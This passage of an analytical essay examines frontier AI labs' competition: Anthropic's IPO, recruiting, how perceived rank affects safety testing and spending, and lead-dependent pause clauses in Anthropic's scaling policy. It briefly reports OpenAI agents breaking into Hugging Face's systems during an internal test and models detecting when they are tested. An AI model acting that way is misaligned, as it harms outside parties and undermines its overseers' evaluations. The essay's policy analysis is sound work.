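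The prospectus cover states Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation to "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against other aims, so investors knew that safety decisions could cost them money. Axios had suggested in June that this legal form might lead some investors to discount the stock. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus nevertheless plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic would not slow development on its own, which would have reassured investors worried that the company might lose its place at the frontier.

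### The listing

Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. The next day it set the price at $83, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the amount raised at a record $81.3 billion, or about 980 million shares at $83. The amendment allowed for at most 949 million, including the banks' option to buy extra shares, so Anthropic apparently enlarged the offering at the last moment.

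At $70 a share, Anthropic would have had to sell about 1.16 billion shares to raise the same amount, 19% more than at the higher offer price. Investors' confidence therefore spared the existing owners dilution from about 180 million additional shares, worth about $15 billion at the offer price.

Reports of the valuation looked contradictory. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gave $1.5 trillion at the offer price, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a lower figure for the following day, after the shares had risen. The $1.5 trillion is fully diluted, which means that it includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees. The $1.3 trillion probably counts only shares that already exist. The two figures imply about 18.1 billion and 13.4 billion shares, which give these approximate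 values:

| Moment | Share price | Fully diluted value | Value of existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, November 18 | $83 | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Opening trade, November 19 | $111 | $2.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Close, November 19 | $97 | $1.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| About November 24 | $82 | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| December 1 | $110 | $2.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

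Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their IPO price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed 17% above it (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), on a day when US share indexes were at seven-month lows. American listings since 1980 have risen about 19% on average on their first day, according to the economist Jay Ritter, because banks usually set the price low enough to be sure of selling every share. Anthropic's first-day rise is therefore not good evidence of unusual confidence in the company.

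The rise also gave Anthropic no money, because the company had already sold its shares at $83. The extra $14 a share, nearly $14 billion in all, went to whoever bought in the offering. A higher market price helps a company later, when it sells more shares, buys another firm or pays employees in stock.

Anthropic's shares rose by about a third in the week to December 1. Pejic attributes the rise to the company's inclusion in a major MSCI share index and to news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. Only the encryption news concerns what the models can do, since index funds have to buy whatever is in the index, even if their managers think Anthropic is falling behind. The rise added some $375 billion to the value of the existing shares, and an event study could not easily divide that sum between the two causes.

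### Does the first to list take money from rivals?

Analysts cited in the Washington Examiner in June expected that whichever lab went public first would leave less money for the second. Axios advised readers not to pay much attention to the order, arguing that Wall Street already knew both companies and that investors could compare them because OpenAI would probably have published its own prospectus by the time Anthropic set a price.

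OpenAI did not do so, and Parekh wrote in late October that its listing was now expected in 2027. Anthropic therefore sold its shares without competing against an OpenAI prospectus. Selling first did not necessarily use up the money OpenAI needed. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and investors still had $81.3 billion for Anthropic five months later. That is little more than a thousandth of the value of all US shares. Funds that specialize in AI might not have the capacity to buy OpenAI's shares too, but the market as a whole would.

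Pejic argues more convincingly that going public first mattered because Anthropic's accounts and share price now give investors something to compare OpenAI with. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, against $10 billion at OpenAI. Pejic puts OpenAI's operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies do not use the same accounting. He expects a public offering to value OpenAI well below the $1.25 trillion it was last seeking privately.

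OpenAI would have had the same losses if it had listed first, but investors might have seen them differently without a profitable quarter at Anthropic for comparison. Pejic also blames higher interest rates and growing political hostility to AI for making listings harder, and both would have hurt OpenAI in either order. He describes Anthropic's price as a disappointment compared with an expected $2 trillion, but *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the expectation before the sale as $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

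Daily prices for OpenAI shares in private sales would help show whether investors were moving money from OpenAI to Anthropic or comparing the two companies' results. If prices fell when Anthropic announced strong demand for its offering, before it released any new accounts, investors may have been moving money. If they fell when Anthropic published its results, the comparison was the more likely cause.

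### Whether recruits follow the leader

Labs need researchers as well as chips, and a researcher who takes part of their pay in shares is also an investor. A lab with a high and rising valuation can offer researchers a pay package that includes little cash. A researcher who thinks the lab is falling behind will value the same shares less and ask for more pay.

A lab seen as behind can still recruit if it pays enough, as Meta did in 2025. After Llama 4 was poorly received, Meta made very large offers to researchers at other labs and hired several well-known ones from OpenAI. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed how common such offers were.

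Money and standing do not fully explain where engineers choose to work, however. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and engineers at Google DeepMind nearly eleven times as likely. OpenAI had far more users and a much higher valuation than Anthropic at the time, so the engineers who left it for Anthropic were not simply joining the lab that most people thought was ahead.

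Anthropic's reputation for safety is one possible reason. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Samin, a critic of Anthropic, claims that dozens of its employees work on making models more capable only because they want a careful company at the frontier, and would refuse the same job at OpenAI or DeepMind. Samin gives no data and thinks those employees are mistaken. If the claim is right, a reputation for caution helps Anthropic build stronger models, which adds to the lead its rivals are racing to close.

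SignalFire's ratios could have a simpler cause, since a small, fast-growing company hires from everyone and its shares have more room to rise. Some researchers also choose a lab for its computing power, as SemiAnalysis suggested when Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google. The labs have better evidence than outsiders because they know which candidates turned them down and when. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dario Amodei asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so. Comparing those answers from the weeks before and after a rival's launch could show whether recruits respond to news about which lab is ahead.

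## How competitive position affects spending on safety

A lab that attracts money and staff can put them into safety as well as into more capable models, but labs keep most of that split private. Outsiders must rely on partial measures: how many days a lab tests a model before release, how much access it gives outside testers, how many people work on safety and how much computing power they get, and how much safety research the lab publishes.

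### What labs disclose

US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development costs, but not how much of that goes to safety. News accounts of Anthropic's prospectus have covered its revenue, losses and risk warnings, but not a safety budget. The number of safety staff is also becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic says its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan), so a lab could do more safety work with fewer people.

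The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of labs. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveys companies about outside testing, internal use of models and safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the latest survey, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the French developer Mistral did not. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

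OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Monitoring's share of the company's total computing power is smaller. For example, if the monitored models used 30% of a lab's chips, monitoring would use another 6%.

A safety measure can also set a lab back while barely changing the total computing power it uses. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra models might be dangerously good at hacking, and began requiring more secure environments for them. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Other models got 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply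 that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%, so the main loss was time on OpenAI's strongest model.

Some decisions serve both safety and competition. OpenAI hid the step-by-step reasoning of its o1-preview model from users. Pachocki has said that the main purpose was to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, and that preventing rivals from training on it was secondary. A researcher adding up safety spending would have to decide whether to count any revenue OpenAI lost because users disliked not seeing the reasoning.

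### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance and that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry. The staff had about a week to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. One unnamed person complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

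That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch the model before Google's event. According to its sources, the safety staff had nine days and worked 20-hour shifts, and a later analysis found that the model was more persuasive than the company's internal standards allowed.

OpenAI told the Post it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been long enough to complete them, but was not the best way to do it. OpenAI later published a "medium" rating for the model's persuasiveness, a level its rules permitted.

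OpenAI has also described a much longer period of testing. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before deployment. Both accounts can be right, because the outside testers worked on successive unfinished versions, while the catastrophic-risk tests came near the end. OpenAI's system card says the outside access ran from early March to late June, so some of it came after the launch in May. The model's new voice features came out later, which may explain the mismatch with the OECD document.

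Google had announced its conference date months earlier, so OpenAI knew when its rival would make news. OpenAI planned to go first, which it could still do if a test finished on May 12 but not if it finished on May 15. A fixed date like this puts more pressure on the last few days of testing than a vague fear of being overtaken would.

The release of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a lab shortening safety tests because of a rival, but it is weaker evidence of how beliefs about who is ahead affect testing. Most people still thought OpenAI was ahead, although Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had briefly taken first place on Arena in March. OpenAI may simply have wanted the publicity, which Google's announcements would have threatened even if Google's models were worse.

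### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was supposed to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, says that the promised computing power "never fully materialized". In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people who said the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

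The promise was also vague. It could have meant a fifth of OpenAI's existing chips for all four years, or a fifth of one year's computing power spread over four. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023, the team would get 20 units a year on the first reading and 5 on the second. Because the promise covered only what OpenAI had already secured, the team's share would shrink as the company bought more. After a tenfold increase, 20 units would be 2% of the total. OpenAI could have provided most of the computing power in later years, but it dissolved the team after ten months.

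OpenAI made the promise when most people thought it was well ahead, and by these accounts it failed to keep it while it was still seen that way. Being ahead may have made the promise harder to keep, because ChatGPT had far more users than any rival, and OpenAI could have used the chips it gave to safety researchers to serve those users or train its next model.

The team's end was part of a wider loss of safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was his estimate, and it did not include other kinds of safety work.

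### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months and discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and balanced speed and thoroughness well.

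Some of what OpenAI's managers believed at the time is on record. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years, so he still thought it was ahead.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also updated its safety framework that April to say it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This condition applies whether or not the rival is ahead. Similarly, players in the 2026 race experiment responded more clearly to a rival's unsafe move than to their own position.

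Outside testers complained again in July 2026. Some told Axios, for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that labs gave them days instead of weeks for testing. They often had to share one connection to the model, which accepted a limited number of requests. Shorter tests and limited access make each other worse. Suppose three groups equally share a connection that accepts 1,000 requests an hour, and a thorough test needs 100,000 requests. Each group can send 160,000 requests in 20 days, which is enough, but only 32,000 in four days.

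Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that labs give outside testers access to their models voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A group that criticized a lab for rushing might get less time with the lab's next model. Published complaints may therefore understate how much labs rush.

Testers would face some of their difficulties even if labs had no rivals. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and tests that would challenge the best models have become very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

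### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence of safety falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary. OpenAI had said in August that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays".

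*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", although labs can pass off ordinary delays as caution. But OpenAI released the original GPT-6 Astra only 27 days after concluding that it might have critical hacking abilities.

The 2013 race model predicts that labs take the fewest precautions when they are level, and by November OpenAI and Anthropic were level on public models. OpenAI became more careful anyway, probably in part because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. The incident changed both how OpenAI's managers saw the competition and what they knew about the danger.

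Government review may also have made it easier for labs to be cautious without falling behind. In mid-2026, US officials were vetting new models before release, and Altman reportedly told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Tech Brew. If officials hold up a release for two weeks, the lab can use that time for more tests without adding to the delay. It also loses less ground if its rivals' releases are held up too.

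The incident also showed a weakness in counting days of testing before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any public launch. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing company Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important point for preventing harm, because a dangerous model could do damage during training. OpenAI's three-stage plan still brings in outside testers mainly before public release. A lab could therefore spend more on containing its models during training while shortening its testing before release, and outsiders would see only the shorter testing.

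### Four predictions about rank

There are four common predictions about how a lab's perceived rank affects its safety spending. None of them fits every case.

| Prediction | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A lab that feels behind cuts safety to catch up | xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report | Meta's safety grade rose in 2026 while its models trailed |
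| A lab that feels ahead can afford more safety | Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public | OpenAI did not give its safety team the promised computing power |
| A leader that fears losing its place cuts safety | OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's tests | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| A challenger spends on safety to stand out | Anthropic built a reputation for caution while it was smaller than OpenAI | xAI was also a challenger |

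Some of these predictions conflict less than they seem, because how close the race is may matter more than which lab is ahead. Suppose a lab thinks its rival will launch between five and nine weeks from now, with every moment equally likely. If the lab could launch in two weeks, it can add a week of tests and still be first. If it could launch in six weeks, an extra week raises the chance that the rival goes first from 25% to 50%. If it could not launch for ten weeks, it will be second anyway, so it loses only a week's sales by adding a week of tests.

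If the first-mover advantage is large, the labs most tempted to cut tests are those just ahead of a rival or just behind. OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 fit this pattern, because Altman thought its lead was shrinking. The weightlifters and Kaggle teams fit it too, because they responded most when they were close to the front. xAI's missing safety report fits less well if xAI was far behind, but its founder, Elon Musk, called Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world and may have believed the race was close.

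### Safety as a selling point

The fourth prediction depends on whether customers will pay for safety. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and it promoted itself as the careful lab long before its revenue passed OpenAI's. But many of its customers were programmers who thought Claude was better at writing code, so its growth does not show that customers were paying for caution.

Businesses also have more reason to pay for some kinds of safety than for others. A bank loses money if its AI agent leaks account details or makes unauthorized payments, so it will probably pay more for a model that avoids these errors. The bank gains much less from a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, because the filter mainly protects other people. Competition for business customers could therefore lead AI labs to spend more on reliability and data security but little more on reducing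 catastrophic risks.

A lab can also lose customers by restricting how its models are used. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protections in their contracts.

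Customers can reward safety only if they can tell which labs are safe. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants its index to make labs' practices comparable, creating reputational pressure to counter competition that may reward profits over safety.

### Safety grades and perceived rank

For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, where 2.0 is the lowest C and anything under 0.7 is an F.

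| Lab | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The top three are also the labs that people most often describe as leading the race. This fits the idea that labs can spend more on safety when they believe they are ahead, but there are other explanations. Large, well-funded labs can spare people to write safety reports and answer surveys. And if a reputation for safety helps a lab recruit, its safety work may contribute to its position in the race.

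The changes since December are more useful than the ranking, because they compare each lab with itself. OpenAI's grade fell after a winter in which Altman declared a code red over Gemini 3 and analysts thought OpenAI's coding models were behind. OpenAI may have cut safety to catch up, but the lower grade could also reflect two indicators the institute had added since December, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, so even a small effect from the new indicators could have lowered its grade.

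Meta and xAI were both behind, but their rankings moved in opposite directions. In December, Fortune (2025) listed xAI fourth and Meta sixth; by July, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. The institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and noted that several labs had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Meta may have been responding to the law rather than to its rivals.

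The grades are also an imperfect measure of spending. A lab can raise its grade by publishing a policy it already follows, but not by doing an extra month of testing that it never discloses. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the July grades do not cover the Hugging Face incident or OpenAI's response to it. The institute also warned that statements about safety by executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were an unreliable guide to what their companies did.

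### Why a few labs cannot show cause

Among the five American labs, those with more computing power, a rough stand-in for competitive position, tend to have higher safety scores, but with so few labs this pattern could be luck. From most to least computing power, the labs are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. From highest to lowest safety score, they are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.7, where 1 would mean identical orders. Random orders would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time.

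Comparing more labs would reduce the effect of chance, but not the effect of lasting differences between the labs. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic, and Musk runs xAI. Each company might have spent about the same amount on safety whatever its competitive position. Comparing the two mixes the effect of competitive position with the effects of founders, owners and customers.

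News coverage is also selective. Employees sometimes tell reporters when they think their company is rushing, but not when a test takes as long as planned. Reporters are also more likely to ask about rivalry when two launches fall close together. The known cases could therefore make competition look more harmful than it is, although testers' reluctance to criticize labs has the opposite effect.

Better evidence would come from comparing many releases by the same lab. A lab's founders and owners change little from one release to the next, so who founded or owns it could not explain why it tested some models for less time than others. A researcher would need each release's test plan and test records, as well as estimates managers wrote at the time of how far ahead or behind they were and when a rival would launch.

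Such a study could take years. Suppose that unrelated factors make testing times vary between releases with a standard deviation of about ten days, and that feeling behind shortens testing by five days. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, the study would need about 63 releases in which managers felt behind and 63 in which they didn't. Even if five labs shared all their records and each made ten releases a year, collecting that many would take two and a half years.

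Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying false rumors, which change a lab's belief about its position but not the position itself. They would need to collect every false rumor of a rival's launch, including those the lab ignored, and check whether the lab shortened its test plan within days of each one.

Outside testers such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute already know when each lab gave them access, how many requests they could send, and whether they tested the final version or an earlier one. If they published those details in the same form for every release, anyone could check whether access shrank when a rival's launch was near. Labs would have to agree not to punish the testers for publishing.

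## Pause commitments that depend on who is ahead

Some labs' safety rules depend on their rivals' progress. Anthropic promises to delay a very powerful model if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is a lead-dependent commitment, meaning a promise of caution that applies only if a lab believes it is ahead, or that lapses if rivals do not match it. Whether a lab pauses under such a promise depends partly on its guess about its rivals' internal models.

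### What Anthropic promises

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
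| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

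None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, or against one whose safeguards Anthropic cannot assess. The 2013 race model predicts the fewest precautions in roughly that situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Since April it has also stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

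A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

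Anthropic may be close to the second test. METR studied the company's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

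In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. If Anthropic decides that a model is highly capable, whether its promise to stop applies will depend on how far ahead the company thinks it is.

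The evidence Anthropic needs for that is hard to get. The policy does not define "soon" or "significant", and the condition covers every competitor, including those with internal models that Anthropic has never seen. Suppose four rivals each have an independent 5% chance of developing a highly capable model within six months. The chance that none of them will is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. To be 95% sure that none will, Anthropic would have to put each rival's chance no higher than about 1.3%. Amodei has written that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If "soon" means six months, the first situation in the table should almost never arise.

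Anthropic judges all of this itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the company's trust must also approve if a major reason for going ahead is that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable. When Anthropic relies on that argument and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also compare its models with its rivals'. Otherwise, the policy doesn't require it to look for evidence that it is ahead. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

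### When the belief is wrong

Let *B* be the lead in months that Anthropic believes it has, *T* the smallest lead it counts as significant, and *W* the months of work it needs to contain the risk. Suppose that rivals keep advancing at the same speed, so each month of delay uses up a month of lead, and that Anthropic learns nothing new about them. If *B* is larger than *T*, the promised delay is

the smaller of *W* and *B* − *T*.

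If *B* is no larger than *T*, there is no promised delay. With a true lead of five months, *T* = 3 and *W* = 4, the result depends on what Anthropic believes:

| Believed lead | Promised delay | Safety work finished before the promise lapses | True lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None | 5 months |
| 5 months | 2 months | Half | 3 months |
| 8 months | 4 months | All | 1 month |

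If Anthropic underestimates its lead, it has no duty to delay even when it has time to. Even if its estimate is right, the promise lapses with the work half done. Anthropic finishes the work only if it overestimates its lead. But if the true lead were two months instead of five, the four-month delay would leave Anthropic two months behind, and the public would then depend on how careful the new leader was.

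Anthropic also needs clear evidence of a lead before the promise applies, but the promise ends if Anthropic merely stops believing it has one. A rival could therefore end a delay by announcing a strong internal model, even if it exaggerated how good the model was. If a rival kept a strong model secret, the delay would continue and the rival could overtake Anthropic in the meantime.

### From a promise to pause to a condition

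Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, promising to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy organization GovAI, traces how the exceptions to this promise grew. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

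Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government. In February 2026, with version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause and replaced many of its own future obligations with recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

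The reversal matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals have, which is normal because labs usually hide their best models. Suppose Anthropic has a dangerous model without adequate safeguards and has heard only rumors of a similar model at another lab. The 2024 rule called for a pause in this case, because a rumor was not enough to show that the rival was about to pass the threshold. Under the 2026 rule, Anthropic has not promised to delay, because the rumor leaves it without clear evidence that it is ahead.

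Anthropic's main justification was that one lab cannot make AI safe alone. It argued that if careful labs stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, defended the change first of all as a correction of flaws in the old policy's design. One flaw, he argued, was that the old policy pressured staff to conclude that a model had not reached a dangerous level, because declaring that it had would have required security that the company could not achieve in time.

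Karnofsky was also wary of more precise promises about competitors, because labs know little about each other's models and safeguards. A rule requiring a pause without proof of what rivals were doing could commit Anthropic to a long delay that nobody thought was useful. He saw the promises in the appendix as a statement of intentions, and didn't expect them to solve the problem of coordinating several labs. He also thought pausing alone in the politics of early 2026 would mostly encourage rivals and help them raise money.

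Critics replied that Anthropic employees had described the old policy to them as binding, and that people had relied on it when choosing where to work. They also objected that a company has not really committed to anything if it can rewrite a rule once following it becomes burdensome. The old promise was never absolute, since its exceptions had been in print from the start. But Williams and Freund note that the escape clause was in a footnote and that Anthropic did not correct the widespread impression that the pause was binding. The objection about rewriting rules also applies to the new appendix, which the board can change after consulting the trust.

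Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. They also valued Anthropic's new public reports on risk. They worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other labs would weaken their promises without offering anything in return. They added that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

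### Other labs' conditions

Under a clause OpenAI published in April 2025, it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. This involves less guesswork because a release is public, so OpenAI does not have to estimate anyone's hidden progress. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

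OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an older promise that applies when OpenAI is behind. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep this promise, OpenAI's managers would have to believe both that a rival was ahead and that it deserved their trust, and few competitors would readily conclude either. OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic through 2026, when their public models were level.

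Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This condition is about how cautious rivals are, rather than how capable. Meta's framework from the same month depended on rank less directly. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the danger. A model is unlikely to be the only one that enables an attack if a rival already sells a better model, so a lab that believes it is behind would seldom expect to stop under such a rule. Meta has since published a more detailed framework.

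### The incentive not to find a lead

A lab benefits if investors, customers and recruits believe it is ahead. Under Anthropic's appendix, the company could lose months if it formally concluded that it was ahead with a highly capable model. Its managers therefore have a reason to tell one audience that the lead is large and another that it is too small to count.

Both descriptions could be honest, because a lab two months ahead can fairly call itself the leader when selling a product and still not expect to stay ahead for long. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A lead in sales is compatible with his view that the labs' technology is only months apart. Legal risk also discourages labs from overstating a lead in formal documents, and Anthropic's prospectus dwelt on the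 danger of losing to rivals.

The incentive therefore does not prove that Anthropic has misjudged or misreported its position. A launch plan based on a long lead would be stronger evidence if a safety assessment from the same month found no such lead. Anthropic could weaken the incentive by stating now how many months count as a significant lead, before it knows whether that threshold will require it to stop.

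It has a similar incentive when defining "highly capable". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet the test if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the speed of progress, but the model would not meet the test. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway acceleration, which is a reasonable aim, but the narrower test would also be convenient for a lab close to the threshold.

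### The pauses and withheld models of 2026

The two leading labs held back models or stopped training several times in 2026. None of the public explanations relied on a clause about being ahead.

| Decision | Stated reason | Evidence that the lab thought it was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April | To let selected organizations fix software flaws first | Strong for hacking: it expected others to catch up, but not immediately |
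| OpenAI pauses some training in August, and its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 | Security of its research environments | Moderate: it had just claimed that GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model fell short in alignment tests | Moderate, as above, though Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, November | To improve security and alignment | Weak: Amodei described short leads |

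Mythos Preview best fits the idea that a lead lets a lab be more cautious. By Epoch AI's central estimates, it was about four months ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Restricting access to it gave defenders some time, but the restriction would have been pointless if a rival had already been selling an equally good model. Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the policy no longer mentioned hacking among the catastrophic risks it covered. Anthropic also did not promise to stop training when it restricted access.

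Restrictions later that summer are weaker evidence of what the labs believed, because the US government imposed them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

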